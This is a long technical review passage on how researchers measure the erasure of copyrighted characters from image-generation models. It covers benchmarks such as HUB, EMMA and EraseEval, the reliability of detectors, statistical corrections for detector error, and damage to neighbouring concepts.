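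Most names stay the same in translation, so this was a fairly easy test. Mickey is an exception, since Italians call him Topolino. The unedited model drew him from 34.2% of the Italian prompts, compared with 73.1% of the Spanish ones, probably because some Italian prompts used that name.

Testing only English prompts can miss failures that appear when the prompts are translated, even if a celebrity's name stays the same. After Concept Ablation, Taylor Swift appeared in 2.1% of pictures from English prompts but 44.4% of those from translated ones. For Tom Cruise, the rate rose from 0.5% to 37.5%, while for the other eight celebrities it stayed below 10%. Moon and colleagues note the overall rise but don't explain it.

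HUB's averages for translated prompts are best ignored for MACE and Safe Latent Diffusion, because their French, German and Italian figures for characters are identical to those for artists' styles, which must be a copying error. MACE's Spanish and Portuguese figures, 3.7% and 3.3%, look sound.

All five languages use the Latin alphabet. A Chinese user would type 奥特曼 for Ultraman, and the Guangzhou court's order to block prompts "related" to him presumably covers that name. Stable Diffusion 1.5 learned mostly from English captions, so it might fail to draw him from that name even before erasure. Qwen-Image's developers trained it for both Chinese and English, so it would need its own test.

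### Drawing a character from a description

A 2024 study by He and colleagues is the most detailed on prompts that leave out the character's name. It covers models of that time, mainly Playground v2.5, an open image model. The researchers didn't edit any model's weights, so their results show what an unedited model can generate from a description.

They chose 50 characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Mario, Elsa, Batman and Doraemon, and defined two scores. DETECT is the number of characters that appear when the model draws one picture for each:

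$$\mathrm{DETECT} = \sum_{C} d(C, I_C)$$

Here $I_C$ is the picture generated for character $C$, and $d$ is 1 if the detector, GPT-4V, finds the character in it and 0 otherwise. The maximum is 50. Since a useless model would also score 0, the second score, CONS, checks whether the user still gets roughly the right kind of subject:

$$\mathrm{CONS} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{C} P\big(\text{Yes} \mid I_C,\ \text{"Does this figure show } s(C)\text{?"}\big)$$

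The phrase $s(C)$ is a general description, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey, and the probability comes from a model that answers questions about pictures. CONS was about 0.75 when the prompts used the characters' names, and it fell to 0.33 when the team replaced three letters of each name at random. CONS covers only the main subject, so a picture can score well even if its background or style is wrong.

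Playground drew about 60% of the characters from their names and about 48% from 60-word descriptions written by GPT-4. The team generated 100 descriptions of each character and ranked them by how close they were to the name in the model's text encoder. The closest descriptions produced 24 characters, and the most distant produced 16.

Lists of keywords worked even better. GPT-4 suggested 50 keywords for each character, and the team compared several ways of picking the best. The most effective was to pick those that appeared most often alongside the character's name in the captions of LAION-2B, a large collection of web images widely used to train image models. This makes sense because training links a word that often appears in Mario's captions, such as "plumber", to his appearance in much the same way as it links his name.

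Five keywords chosen in this way produced 19.67 characters on average over three runs, nearly as many as the 21.00 from descriptions in the same test. All 50 keywords produced 29.67, compared with 30.33 from the names. But the team asked GPT-4 for any words closely related to the character, not only words about appearance, so some lists may have included words that come close to being the character's name.

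Misspelled names were much less effective. With one letter replaced at random, the model drew only 8 of the 50 characters, and with three replaced it drew one. Testing with many misspellings would make any edit look successful, because the unedited model rarely draws the characters from them either. Slight alterations did work on the service in the Guangzhou case, where users changed the blocked keywords and still got Ultraman.

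### Safeguards that leave the model alone

He et al. also tested two safeguards that an image service can add without editing its model. Prompt rewriting uses a language model to replace the request with a description of a similar but different character. Negative prompting gives the image model a list of words to steer away from.

| Safeguard on Playground v2.5 | Characters detected, out of 50 | CONS |
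|---|---|---|
| None | 30.33 | 0.75 |
| Negative prompt with name and ten keywords | 20.67 | 0.72 |
| Rewriting | 14.33 | 0.80 |
| Rewriting, with name as negative prompt | 7.67 | 0.81 |
| Rewriting, with name and ten keywords as negative prompt | 4.33 | 0.81 |

Rewriting the prompts halved the number of characters generated, but many were still recognisable. The rewritten prompts that failed contained more of the five strongest caption keywords than the ones that worked, 0.67 on average compared with 0.39. Using the character's name as the negative prompt helped, but using the phrase "copyrighted character" did not.

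The full combination also reduced the count on other models, from 33.00 to 1.67 on SDXL and from 33.67 to 2.00 on DeepFloyd IF, but only from 28.33 to 11.33 on the video model VideoFusion. On SDXL, 5% of the original count remained, the same share that UCE left in HUB. This comparison is rough because the models, characters and detectors were all different, but it suggests that researchers should compare new erasure methods with these simple safeguards as well as with other edits.

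The combination is harder to use in practice because the service has to know which character to put in the negative prompt, and He and colleagues assumed that it did. To check this assumption, they asked a language model whether each of 200 character descriptions and 200 ordinary prompts resembled a copyrighted character. The model recognised 94% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged about 3% of the ordinary prompts.

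Once the service has the right name, using it as a negative prompt works better against descriptions than against requests that name the character. Without rewriting, the negative prompt reduced the count from 21.00 to 10.33 for 60-word descriptions and from 29.67 to 16.00 for lists of 50 keywords, but only from 30.33 to 23.67 for names. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) explores a related safeguard that includes telling the model to be creative and not to infringe any copyright.

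### Image services in 2026

Current commercial models still draw protected characters. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen widely used models in March 2026 for a Sony report, *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*. They ran three open models themselves and used eleven private ones through the providers' services. All fourteen readily produced recognisable protected material, although every private model refused some requests, at widely varying rates.

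The test covers 201 subjects, of which 116 are fictional characters and the rest are celebrities and company logos. The characters include less famous ones and come from East and Southeast Asia as well as the West. Each subject has nine prompts. One gives only the name, and two add a description of up to 60 words to the name. The other six leave the name out. Two of these are lists of up to 50 keywords, two are short descriptions and two are longer descriptions.

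Two-thirds of Sony's prompts don't name the subject, whereas HUB's do. An average over Sony's whole set would mostly measure responses to descriptions and keywords, so comparing it with a HUB score would make little sense.

Hoag and colleagues calculate the share of all attempts, including refused ones, that produce protected material. A low rate could mean that the service refuses many requests or that the model can't draw the subject, and a separate refusal rate helps to distinguish these. The wording of the prompts may have made refusals more common. Prompts that name a subject also include its category and origin, such as the series it comes from, and Hoag and colleagues warn that these details may have given the filters extra clues.

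These results come from tests of whole services, including their filters, so they don't show whether any provider has edited its model to erase characters. The large published tests of erasure with varied prompts still use Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.1.

### Descriptions after an edit

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tests whether erased concepts return when a prompt describes them. The benchmark has 206 concepts in five groups. Its explicit prompts contain the concept's name, either as a plain word or joined to another, as in "cutecat". Its implicit prompts omit the name and use synonyms such as "kitten", short descriptions or long ones. One description of "dog" mentions a loyal, energetic companion with a wagging tail that is often eager for a walk.

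The team generated 30 pictures per prompt and used a classifier to check each one for the target. The score, called erasing ability, is the percentage of pictures in which the classifier doesn't detect the target.

After MACE erased everyday objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the erased object was absent from 98.6% of pictures when the prompt simply named it, but from only 70.5% when the prompt gave a long description instead. The figure fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for ESD and from 82.6% to 73.8% for UCE. MACE did best on plain names and UCE on long descriptions, so the ranking of methods depends on the choice of prompts.

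These drops fit the earlier explanation of cross-attention. In this test MACE replaced objects with "sky", so the word "cat" now steers the model towards a sky. But a long description of a cat uses words like "whiskers" and "purring", which the edit didn't target, and the model can still generate a cat from them.

*EMMA* also has a "copyright" group, which consists of 30 company logos, including those of Heineken, BMW, McDonald's, Marvel and Barbie. A logo is usually a fixed flat design, often with lettering, whereas a character has to be recognisable in any pose, so results for this group are little evidence of how well a method removes Snoopy or Mario.

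They do show how misleading a raw score can be. MACE scored an apparently excellent 89.5 on long descriptions of logos, but the unedited model scored 84.2 on the same prompts because it couldn't draw most of the logos from a description.

The descriptions were clear enough to people. In a check reported in the supplement to *EMMA*, four native English speakers matched each description in a sample to one of five possible concepts. They chose correctly about nine times in ten overall, and every time for logos. So a description that people understand may still be useless for testing a particular model.

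### Reading every score against the unedited model

The remedy is to run the same prompts on the unedited model and report both rates. If the target appears in a share $p_0$ of pictures before the edit and $p_1$ after it, the fraction that survives is

$$r = \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

An edit that changes nothing gives $r = 1$, and complete removal gives $r = 0$. The table gives $r$ for Wei and colleagues' results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with their scores first converted to the share of pictures that show the target.

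| Targets and prompts | Unedited | After ESD | After UCE | After MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, plain names | 94.3% | 10.3% (11% survives) | 17.4% (18%) | 1.4% (1%) |
| Objects, long descriptions | 76.8% | 38.3% (50%) | 26.2% (34%) | 29.5% (38%) |
| Logos, plain names | 42.7% | 9.9% (23%) | 6.4% (15%) | 10.2% (24%) |
| Logos, long descriptions | 15.8% | 10.8% (68%) | 11.5% (73%) | 10.5% (66%) |

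MACE's raw results for logos are almost the same for prompts that use names (10.2%) and prompts that use descriptions (10.5%). Compared with the unedited model, though, the edit removed about three-quarters of the logos that users could get by name but only a third of those they could get by description. Part of the 10.5% may be classifier error, since even a modest number of false alarms matters when logos are this rare.

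Concept Ablation did even worse, with the logo appearing in 17.6% of its pictures from long descriptions, slightly more often than before the edit. Its erasing-ability score of 82.4 does not reflect this. For celebrities, the unedited model already scores 92.5 on long descriptions, and Wei and colleagues attribute the high scores there to the original model's failure to draw the right person.

Comparing each character with its own baseline also matters. In HUB, the unedited model drew Pikachu in 85.6% of pictures and Stitch in only 40.1%, perhaps because "stitch" is also an ordinary word. Concept Ablation lowered these rates to 47.7% and 34.1%. That is a relative drop of about 44% for Pikachu and 15% for Stitch, even though Stitch appeared less often after the edit.

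In HUB's test, Mario appeared in only 5.0% of pictures after UCE when the prompts named him. In the test by Pham and colleagues, UCE's average resemblance score for Mario was 77.25 out of 100 on prompts without his name. The two measures aren't equivalent, but the gap is large enough to suggest that UCE mainly cut the link between Mario and his name. A single average over both kinds of prompt would depend mostly on how many of each the tester included.

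Dividing by the baseline doesn't help if the baseline is close to zero. Suppose the unedited model draws a webcomic hero from 5% of descriptions, and 100 pictures from the edited model don't show him at all. The edited model's true rate could still be about 3%, so the edit may have left more than half of the original ability in place. The tester would need thousands more pictures or prompts that work better on the unedited model, such as lists of keywords that often accompany the name in captions.

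Outsiders usually can't measure the baseline for a commercial service. The eleven private models in Sony's test already had filters in place, so only the providers could run the same prompts without them.

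## How a picture is judged to show the character

Every removal rate depends on the detector used to decide whether each picture shows the character. Researchers have used CLIP scores, trained classifiers, vision-language models and people, and the choice can change which erasure method looks best. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) surveyed 20 earlier papers on erasure. Eight judged removal by how well CLIP matched the pictures to text naming the target, seven used a trained classifier, and five included a measure that no other paper in the survey used.

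### CLIP scores

CLIP turns a picture and a text into one vector each. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, usually multiplied by 100. A test for Snoopy compares each picture with a text such as "a drawing of Snoopy", and a lower score is supposed to mean that the picture shows less of him.

No particular score for how well a picture matches its text proves that Snoopy is absent. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Li, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 28.51 for Snoopy before any edit, 23.50 after their own method, SPEED, and 18.38 after RECE. Suppose a picture with Snoopy scores 28.51 and one without him scores 18.38. SPEED's average could then come from a model that still draws a perfect Snoopy about half the time. It could also come from 800 pictures of ordinary dogs, each scoring about 23.5 because a drawing of a dog still matches part of the text.

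In a side-by-side comparison, the sample pictures suggest that SPEED removed both Snoopy and Mickey, although their CLIP scores were still 24.18 and 23.44. RECE made more drastic replacements, such as a landscape for Snoopy, and its scores were lower, at 19.79 and 18.75. A ranking by lowest CLIP score would therefore put RECE first. Li, Wang and colleagues argue, however, that once the character is gone, lowering the score further usually damages other concepts.

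A score that hardly changes after erasure is easier to interpret. Erasing Snoopy and Mickey together with Concept Ablation lowered Mickey's average score only from 26.62 to 26.58, so most of the pictures probably still showed him. Intermediate scores would be easier to interpret if we knew what an ordinary dog scores against the text "Snoopy".

Stable Diffusion 1.x also uses CLIP's text encoder, so the generator and the score may be wrong in the same cases. Fuchi and Takagi avoided that encoder in their tests for this reason.

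### Asking people

To check whether SPEED had erased enough, Li, Wang and colleagues ran a small human study. They sampled 50 pictures per method, apparently for each of three characters (Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob). Thirty people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, voted on whether the character was visually erased. On average, 98.47% voted "yes" for SPEED and 98.76% for RECE. For Snoopy, the figures were 98.20% and 98.93%, so a gap of about five points in CLIP score made almost no difference to viewers.

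These are percentages of votes, not of pictures. They are consistent with 1,500 votes per character, which would mean 27 votes that Snoopy was still present after SPEED. Those votes could have come from 27 people who all saw him in the same picture, which would be one clear failure in a sample of 50, or from stray clicks spread over many pictures. Counting the pictures in which most voters saw Snoopy would distinguish the two cases.

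People can also miss a character they don't know, and someone paid by the task may click "yes" every time. Mixing in pictures from the unedited model would expose both problems, but the published results include no votes on such pictures.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier takes only the picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. For celebrities, researchers often use GIPHY's open-source face detector, which Moon and colleagues report is 98% accurate. They had no comparable classifier for cartoon characters and used a vision-language model instead.

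Many tests count only the classifier's top label. If Snoopy is riding a surfboard and the top label is "surfboard", the test records a successful removal. Three of the 20 papers in Fuchi and Takagi's survey used a stricter rule that the target must be missing from the top few labels.

A classifier also can't distinguish successful removal from a broken model. When Li, Wang and colleagues used SPM to erase 50 celebrities at once, the model produced noise. The face detector recognised none of the targets, so the removal score was perfect. The failure was detectable only because the detector also recognised none of the celebrities the model was supposed to keep.

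The same experiment used celebrities whom the detector was already known to recognise in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Before the edit, the detector identified the 100 targets in 90% of pictures. Choosing targets this way keeps detection errors low, but the results apply only to people the detector recognises reliably. Choosing characters this way would leave out obscure ones, such as the hero of a little-read webcomic.

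### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes one or more pictures and a written question, and answers in words. To judge whether a generated character was similar enough to an existing one for someone to recognise it, He and colleagues used one such model, GPT-4V. They write that a panel of people would ideally label every picture, but that this doesn't scale. For example, HUB, the benchmark by Moon and colleagues, uses ten characters, about 10,000 prompts each and eight models, which requires some 800,000 judgements. At five seconds per picture, one person would need about 1,100 hours.

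HUB's detector receives four pictures made from the same prompt, three by the unedited model as references and one by the edited model. If none of the references shows the character, the detector must return "wrong". Otherwise it lists the character's features, compares them with the edited model's picture and returns "yes", "no" or "idk", with "idk" used for doubtful cases and partial resemblance.

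The references help with obscure characters because the detector doesn't need to already know what they look like. But if the unedited model rarely draws the character properly, many comparisons will result in "wrong". Official artwork would be a better reference for such characters.

Using the same prompt for all four pictures also has a disadvantage, because the pictures are likely to share a setting as well as a character. Moon and colleagues print a detector response that lists red mushrooms and a green, bushy background among the signs that the references show Mario. The response also describes the fourth picture's green hat as a match for his red cap, although it concludes that the picture does not show him. With reasoning like this, the detector might well output "yes" for a picture of an ordinary plumber in a mushroom landscape. A tester could measure the problem by running the detector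 on scenes that contain everything in the prompt except Mario.

Moon and colleagues checked their detector on a dataset of Disney characters and Universal's Minions, with about 90 pictures of each character. They tried two vision-language models and used InternVL for their main results.

| Character | Found by InternVL2.5-8B | Found by Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Duck | 82.2% | 86.9% |
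| Mickey Mouse | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| Minion | 80.0% | 91.3% |
| Olaf | 83.3% | 79.8% |
| Winnie the Pooh | 80.3% | 98.7% |
| Average | 83.2% | 85.1% |
| False alarms, average | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The paper's appendix shows that the averages of 83.2% and 85.1%, which the main text calls accuracies, are sensitivities. Sensitivity is the share of pictures with the character in which the detector finds it. Specificity, the share of pictures without the character in which the detector does not find it, was 98.5% for InternVL and 99.5% for Qwen.

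The averages are similar, but the results vary widely between characters. Qwen missed Mickey in 31% of the pictures that showed him and InternVL in only 10%, so an edit to remove Mickey would look more successful if Qwen judged it. Mickey is the only one of these five characters among HUB's ten targets, and the detector's sensitivity for Snoopy or Pikachu could be quite different.

Low detection rates before an edit are harder to explain, because the model may have failed to draw the character or the detector may have missed it. Li, Fu and colleagues chose characters that they describe as reliably generated, yet their two detectors found them in only 66.9% and 64.7% of the unedited model's pictures. Either kind of error could account for the remaining third or so, but both probably contributed. People would have to label some of the unedited pictures to measure how much each did.

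The detectors also gave different results for some erasure methods. For the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, LLaVA-1.5 detected the character in 42.3% of pictures and BLIP-3 in 50.3%. For TraSCE, another inference-time method, LLaVA-1.5 had the higher rate, at 9.5% compared with 5.7% for BLIP-3. Gaps of this size make it risky to compare rates from papers that used different detectors.

The wording of the question can also affect whether a model recognises a character. Fuchi and Takagi generated a picture of wooden moai, the giant heads of Easter Island, and asked several models to describe it. LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-3 described large statues with human faces but never used the word "moai". GPT-4o did, though it wrongly described them as stone. PaliGemma recognised them when asked about moai by name. This is only one picture, but it suggests that open descriptions miss characters that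 a direct question would detect. A direct question may also produce more false alarms, because it suggests the answer.

### Scores that mix detection with similarity

Fuchi and Takagi combine both kinds of question in a benchmark called EraseEval. Let $x$ be a picture from the unedited model and $x'$ a picture from the edited model, both from the same prompt. The first two of its four scores are

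$$M_1 = \lambda\cos\big(T(x),\,T(x')\big), \qquad M_2 = \lambda\cos\big(I(x),\,I(x')\big)$$

The prompt for $M_1$ names the target. GPT-4o writes a caption for each picture, and $T$ turns the caption into a vector. The prompt for $M_2$ suggests the target without naming it, and $I$ turns the picture itself into a vector. The factor $\lambda$ is 0 if the caption and the answer to a separate yes/no question both indicate that the target is in $x'$, and 1 otherwise. The other two scores, $M_3$ and $M_4$, measure damage to ordinary pictures, and the overall score is the geometric mean of all four.

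Fuchi and Takagi tested eleven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with five pictures per prompt. For Pikachu, $M_1$ was between 0.95 and 0.97 for every method, but $M_2$ varied widely.

| Method | $M_1$, prompt names Pikachu | $M_2$, prompt only suggests him |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| ESD | 0.973 | 0.083 |
| SalUn | 0.970 | 0.166 |
| SPM | 0.964 | 0.446 |
| UCE | 0.971 | 0.611 |
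| MACE | 0.973 | 0.624 |
| LocoEdit | 0.965 | 0.709 |

The zero for Concept Ablation means both judges found Pikachu in every picture from the prompts without his name. Its overall score is therefore also zero, while LocoEdit's is about 0.90.

The high values of $M_1$ are less informative than they seem. SDD, one of the eleven methods, damaged the model so badly that its CLIP score on ordinary captions fell to 34% of the original, yet SDD still scored 0.948 on $M_1$. Captions written in the same style apparently get a high similarity score whatever the pictures show, so in practice $M_1$ mostly measures whether the two judges agreed that they saw Pikachu.

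Concept Ablation's $M_1$ is also hard to reconcile with HUB, where the method left Pikachu in 47.7% of pictures. At that rate, the chance that none of five independent pictures would show Pikachu is only about 4%. The anchors, prompts and detectors all differed, and any of these could explain the discrepancy.

Requiring both judges to agree reduces false alarms but misses more characters that survived the edit. If each judge finds 85% of the Pikachus and their misses are unrelated, both find only 72%. A missed Pikachu can raise $M_2$, which increases with similarity to a picture that showed him. An edit that did nothing would score close to 1 on every picture where either judge missed him.

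Other benchmarks leave out the yes/no decision. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Dataset and Benchmark for Copyright Infringement Unlearning from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built a benchmark called CPDM that compares each generated picture with a particular original. It covers artists' styles, portraits, illustrations and 200 figures from animation and other art. Its similarity score is

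$$\mathrm{CM} = 1 - \mathrm{Norm}(M_{sem} \times M_{style})^2$$

The semantic distance $M_{sem}$ is the average squared difference between the CLIP vectors of the two pictures. The style distance $M_{style}$ uses InceptionV3, a network trained to recognise objects, to compare which visual features tend to occur together in each picture, so it reflects texture and colour more than layout. Norm limits the product to a fixed range and rescales it so that CM is high when the pictures are similar.

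The formula multiplies the distances, so CM is high if either one is very small. An ordinary dog in a close imitation of Schulz's line could therefore score as similar to a Snoopy strip on style alone. The scale is also compressed at the top, since squaring gives a pair halfway along the range a score of about 75%. In one test, Ma and colleagues compared an illustrator's work with pictures from a general model that, by their account, could not directly replicate such a style, and the score was still 91.92%. After they trained the model on that illustrator's pictures, the score was 99.69%.

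To justify combining the two distances, they compared 100 generated pictures with the works of the ten artists they imitated. The semantic distance alone missed some differences and the style distance alone exaggerated others, while CM matched pictures to their originals better. They also found CM "fairly consistent" with 119 human evaluations of 100 sets of pictures. Neither check shows whether CM can identify the same character in a new pose or drawing style.

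### Correcting the rate for detector errors

When a detector gives yes/no answers, a tester can correct the observed rate if its sensitivity and specificity are known. The observed rate contains characters that the detector found and false alarms from pictures without them:

$$\text{observed} = \text{true}\times\text{sensitivity} + (1-\text{true})\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

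$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a detector finds Snoopy in 6% of an edited model's pictures. The true rate could be higher or lower, depending on the errors.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate if 6% observed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 8.6% |
| 70% | 98% | 5.9% |
| 85.1% (Qwen's average) | 99.5% | 6.5% |
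| 83.2% (InternVL's average) | 98.5% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 94% | 0% |

In the second row, the two kinds of error almost cancel out. Out of 1,000 pictures, about 59 show Snoopy, and the detector flags 41 of them. It also wrongly flags about 19 of the other 941, for a total of 60. In the last row, false alarms account for the whole observed rate.

A single accuracy figure is not enough to work out the true rate from the observed rate. He and colleagues give GPT-4V an accuracy of 82.5%. On a test set where half the pictures show a character, a detector with 65% sensitivity and perfect specificity would have that accuracy, and so would one with perfect sensitivity and 65% specificity. With the first detector, an observed rate of 6% means a true rate of 9.2%. The second would flag about 35% of pictures even if the character never appeared, so it should hardly ever report a rate as low as 6%. Accuracy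 also depends on how many of the test pictures show the character. If only 6% show Snoopy, a detector that always answers "no" is 94% accurate.

False alarms matter most for the strongest edits. In HUB, the detector found the ten characters in 68.3% of the unedited model's pictures and in 3.4% after UCE. Correcting for InternVL's average error rates changes these figures to about 82% and 2.3%, so the rate after UCE falls from 5% to 3% of the unedited model's rate. For Concept Ablation, this share hardly changes, from 48% to 47%. The corrected figures are only illustrative, because they assume that error rates from five other sets of pictures apply to HUB's characters.

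### When the detector finds nothing

How much room a result of zero leaves for failures depends on the number of pictures. If the true rate is $p$ and the pictures are independent, a perfect detector finds nothing in $n$ pictures with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result can't rule out at the 95% confidence level:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

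If a detector finds the character in none of 100 test pictures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that produced a million such pictures would draw the character about 30,000 times. To rule out a rate above 1%, a tester would need about 300 pictures without a detection, and to rule out a rate above 0.1%, about 3,000. These figures assume that the detector never misses the character. If it detects only 70% of the pictures that show the character, the limit for 100 pictures rises to about 4.2%.

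The pictures also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Ten pictures from each of ten prompts amount to fewer than 100 independent tests if some prompts bring Snoopy back much more often than others. In the extreme case, where each prompt either always or never produces him, there are only ten independent results.

### Near-misses

A yes/no answer doesn't suit a picture whose figure only partly resembles Snoopy. In HUB, the right answer for such a picture would often be "idk". If the target proportion counts only "yes" answers, the picture counts as a successful removal. Publishing the share of "idk" answers separately would show how often the edited model still produces doubtful pictures.

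Near-misses also make the correction less reliable, because testers usually measure sensitivity on clear pictures of a character, not on altered ones. If sensitivity is 70% for clear pictures but only 40% for the edited model's pictures, an observed rate of 6% with no false alarms means a true rate of 15%, not 8.6%. Li, Fu and colleagues cite the low detection rates after their edit as evidence that it can "deceive multi-modal large models". But one would also expect low detection rates if the pictures still showed part of the character.

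The safest remedy is for people to label a sample of the edited model's own pictures. Suppose the detector flags 600 pictures out of 10,000. People look at 200 of the flagged pictures and see the character in 140, then look at 500 of the others and see it in five. The estimated true rate is

$$0.06\times 0.70 + 0.94\times 0.01 \approx 5.1\%$$

This method doesn't assume the detector performs as well on edited pictures as on clean ones. The unflagged pictures need the larger sample because there are many more of them. If people had found the character in ten of the 500 unflagged pictures sampled, instead of five, the estimate would have risen to 6.1%.

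## Checking neighbouring characters and the rest of the picture

An edit that removes Snoopy almost completely may also leave the model unable to draw Mickey Mouse, or the beach on which the user wanted Snoopy to stand. Early papers mostly checked for such damage with a general quality score on unrelated prompts. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) says that researchers increasingly also report results for close neighbours of the target and for prompts that combine several things.

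### Erasing Snoopy, then Mickey, then SpongeBob

Several teams use the test that Lyu and colleagues built around Snoopy. The tester first erases Snoopy alone, then Snoopy and Mickey together, and finally Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob, which leaves only Pikachu as a neighbour. The table gives the FID between pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after editing, so a lower number means less change.

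| Method | SpongeBob, 1 target | SpongeBob, 2 targets | Pikachu, 2 targets | Pikachu, 3 targets | "Legislator", 1 target | "Legislator", 3 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 113.9 | 145.7 | 114.3 | 137.2 | 55.2 | 74.0 |
| Concept Ablation | 79.5 | 112.2 | 105.4 | 102.8 | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| Selective Amnesia | 57.7 | 148.3 | 129.5 | 167.8 | 47.4 | 185.3 |
| SPM | 30.8 | 36.5 | 26.7 | 33.2 | 7.4 | 20.7 |

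Selective Amnesia did fairly well with one target but much worse with more. Its score for "legislator", a concept unrelated to cartoons, nearly quadrupled. A general quality check would have barely detected this. On everyday captions, the FID between its pictures and real photographs rose only from 16.8 to 18.3 as the number of targets went from one to three.

SPM, the team's own method, changed the other concepts least. But these scores need to be read alongside a removal score, because an edit that does nothing would also leave the other concepts unchanged. When the only options were Snoopy and his substitute, CLIP still classified about 80% of SPM's pictures as Snoopy, compared with 22% of ESD's. The sample pictures suggest that SPM did remove him, so CLIP's results may reflect leftover features such as the general look of a cartoon dog.

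Li, Wang and colleagues repeated the test on the same model and added Hello Kitty, who is never a target. They also computed the neighbours' CLIP scores, which help to interpret the FID. These are their results for Pikachu.

| Method | FID, 1 target | FID, 2 targets | FID, 3 targets | CLIP score, 3 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | – | – | 27.44 |
| SPEED | 16.8 | 22.5 | 21.4 | 27.47 |
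| UCE | 19.1 | 23.5 | 29.2 | 27.45 |
| SPM | 19.8 | 27.1 | 37.5 | 27.45 |
| RECE | 22.0 | 26.1 | 40.5 | 27.34 |
| Concept Ablation | 26.1 | 35.6 | 46.5 | 27.36 |
| SPM without its prompt gate | 26.0 | 42.6 | 66.2 | 26.68 |
| MACE | 65.7 | 91.7 | 110.1 | 19.76 |

SPEED does clearly best on FID. The first five methods have nearly the same CLIP scores as each other and the unedited model, so they probably all still draw a recognisable Pikachu. Only MACE seems not to, since its score for Pikachu is about as low as its score for Snoopy (19.86), the character it was supposed to erase. An FID of 20 to 45 in this test therefore seems to mean that Pikachu looks somewhat different, perhaps in pose or background, but is still recognisable.

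The two rows for SPM differ only in its gate, which weakens the correction when a prompt doesn't resemble the target's name. With three targets, switching the gate off raises the FID from 37.5 to 66.2. Much of SPM's preservation thus comes from weakening the correction on prompts about other characters. If a user asked for Snoopy and Pikachu together, the name "Snoopy" would trigger the full correction, and a test with one character per prompt doesn't measure how that would affect Pikachu.

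FID scores from the two studies shouldn't be mixed. When only Snoopy was erased, Concept Ablation's FID for Mickey was 111 in the first study and 37 in the second. SPM's scores for Mickey were much closer (28 and 31), so the gap probably comes more from how each team set up Concept Ablation than from how they computed FID.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DuMo*, ran the same sequence with LPIPS, a measure that uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look. Identical pictures score 0. Their method, DuMo, freezes the original network and adds a trained copy of its encoder. The copy affects only the skip connections, shortcuts that mostly carry style and fine detail to the later layers. Their overall score is

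$$\mathrm{LPIPS}_{da} = \text{average LPIPS of erased characters} - \text{average LPIPS of remaining characters}$$

| Method | Pikachu, 1 target | Pikachu, 2 targets | Pikachu, 3 targets | Erased characters, 3 targets | Overall score, 3 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 0.313 | 0.367 | 0.445 | 0.553 | 0.108 |
| UCE | 0.242 | 0.316 | 0.393 | 0.535 | 0.142 |
| MACE | 0.229 | 0.288 | 0.434 | 0.501 | 0.067 |
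| SPM | 0.033 | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.406 | 0.302 |
| DuMo | 0.046 | 0.092 | 0.122 | 0.566 | 0.444 |

Under every method here, Pikachu changes more with each added target. UCE looks much worse by LPIPS, changing Pikachu about seven times as much as SPM does, than it did by FID, where the two were level after one erasure. This makes sense if UCE still draws good Pikachus but different ones than before, because LPIPS compares pictures one by one while FID compares whole sets.

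I am cautious about DuMo's lead in the last column, which comes from larger changes to its pictures of the erased characters. SPM changed Pikachu slightly less. A larger change isn't necessarily a better removal, because turning Snoopy on a beach into an ordinary dog on the same beach scores lower than turning the whole picture into an empty forest, although the user would much prefer the dog.

### Who counts as a neighbour

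Lyu and colleagues chose neighbours by how close their names are to "Snoopy" in CLIP's text vocabulary, and Han and colleagues applied the same criterion to a list of well-known cartoon characters. Text similarity is a reasonable starting point, since most of these edits change the text vectors or the layers that process them. But neither test includes Charlie Brown or Woodstock, who appear in the same strips as Snoopy, or a white cartoon dog by another artist.

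Erasing a character can damage another from the same franchise far more than it damages the average neighbour. For each target, Moon and colleagues took the 100 words from the dictionary database WordNet that CLIP rated closest to it, and generated ten pictures of each with the prompt "a photo of [word]". Mickey's list included Minnie Mouse, who appeared in nine of the ten pictures from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 and in none after ESD, UCE, Receler or MACE had erased Mickey.

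For UCE, the average over Mickey's full list of neighbours fell only from 72.7% to 60.8%, which doesn't show that Minnie has gone. A report should therefore give the result for the worst-affected neighbour as well as the average. Concept Ablation kept Minnie in nine of ten pictures, but it also left Mickey in 46% of the pictures whose prompts named him.

It is hard to say why erasing Mickey also removed Minnie, because she looks like him, shares the name "Mouse", and usually appears with him. Testing Donald Duck, who belongs to the same franchise but looks different, and an unnamed cartoon mouse from outside the franchise that looks like Mickey would help to separate these explanations.

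The Snoopy test counts it as a success when the model still draws Mickey and Pikachu. Checking these characters helps measure how precisely an edit works, but their owners may want them erased next. For an image service, the neighbours worth protecting are ordinary beagles, generic cartoon mice, characters it has licensed, and those in the public domain, such as the 1928 Mickey.

### Neighbours on the retain list

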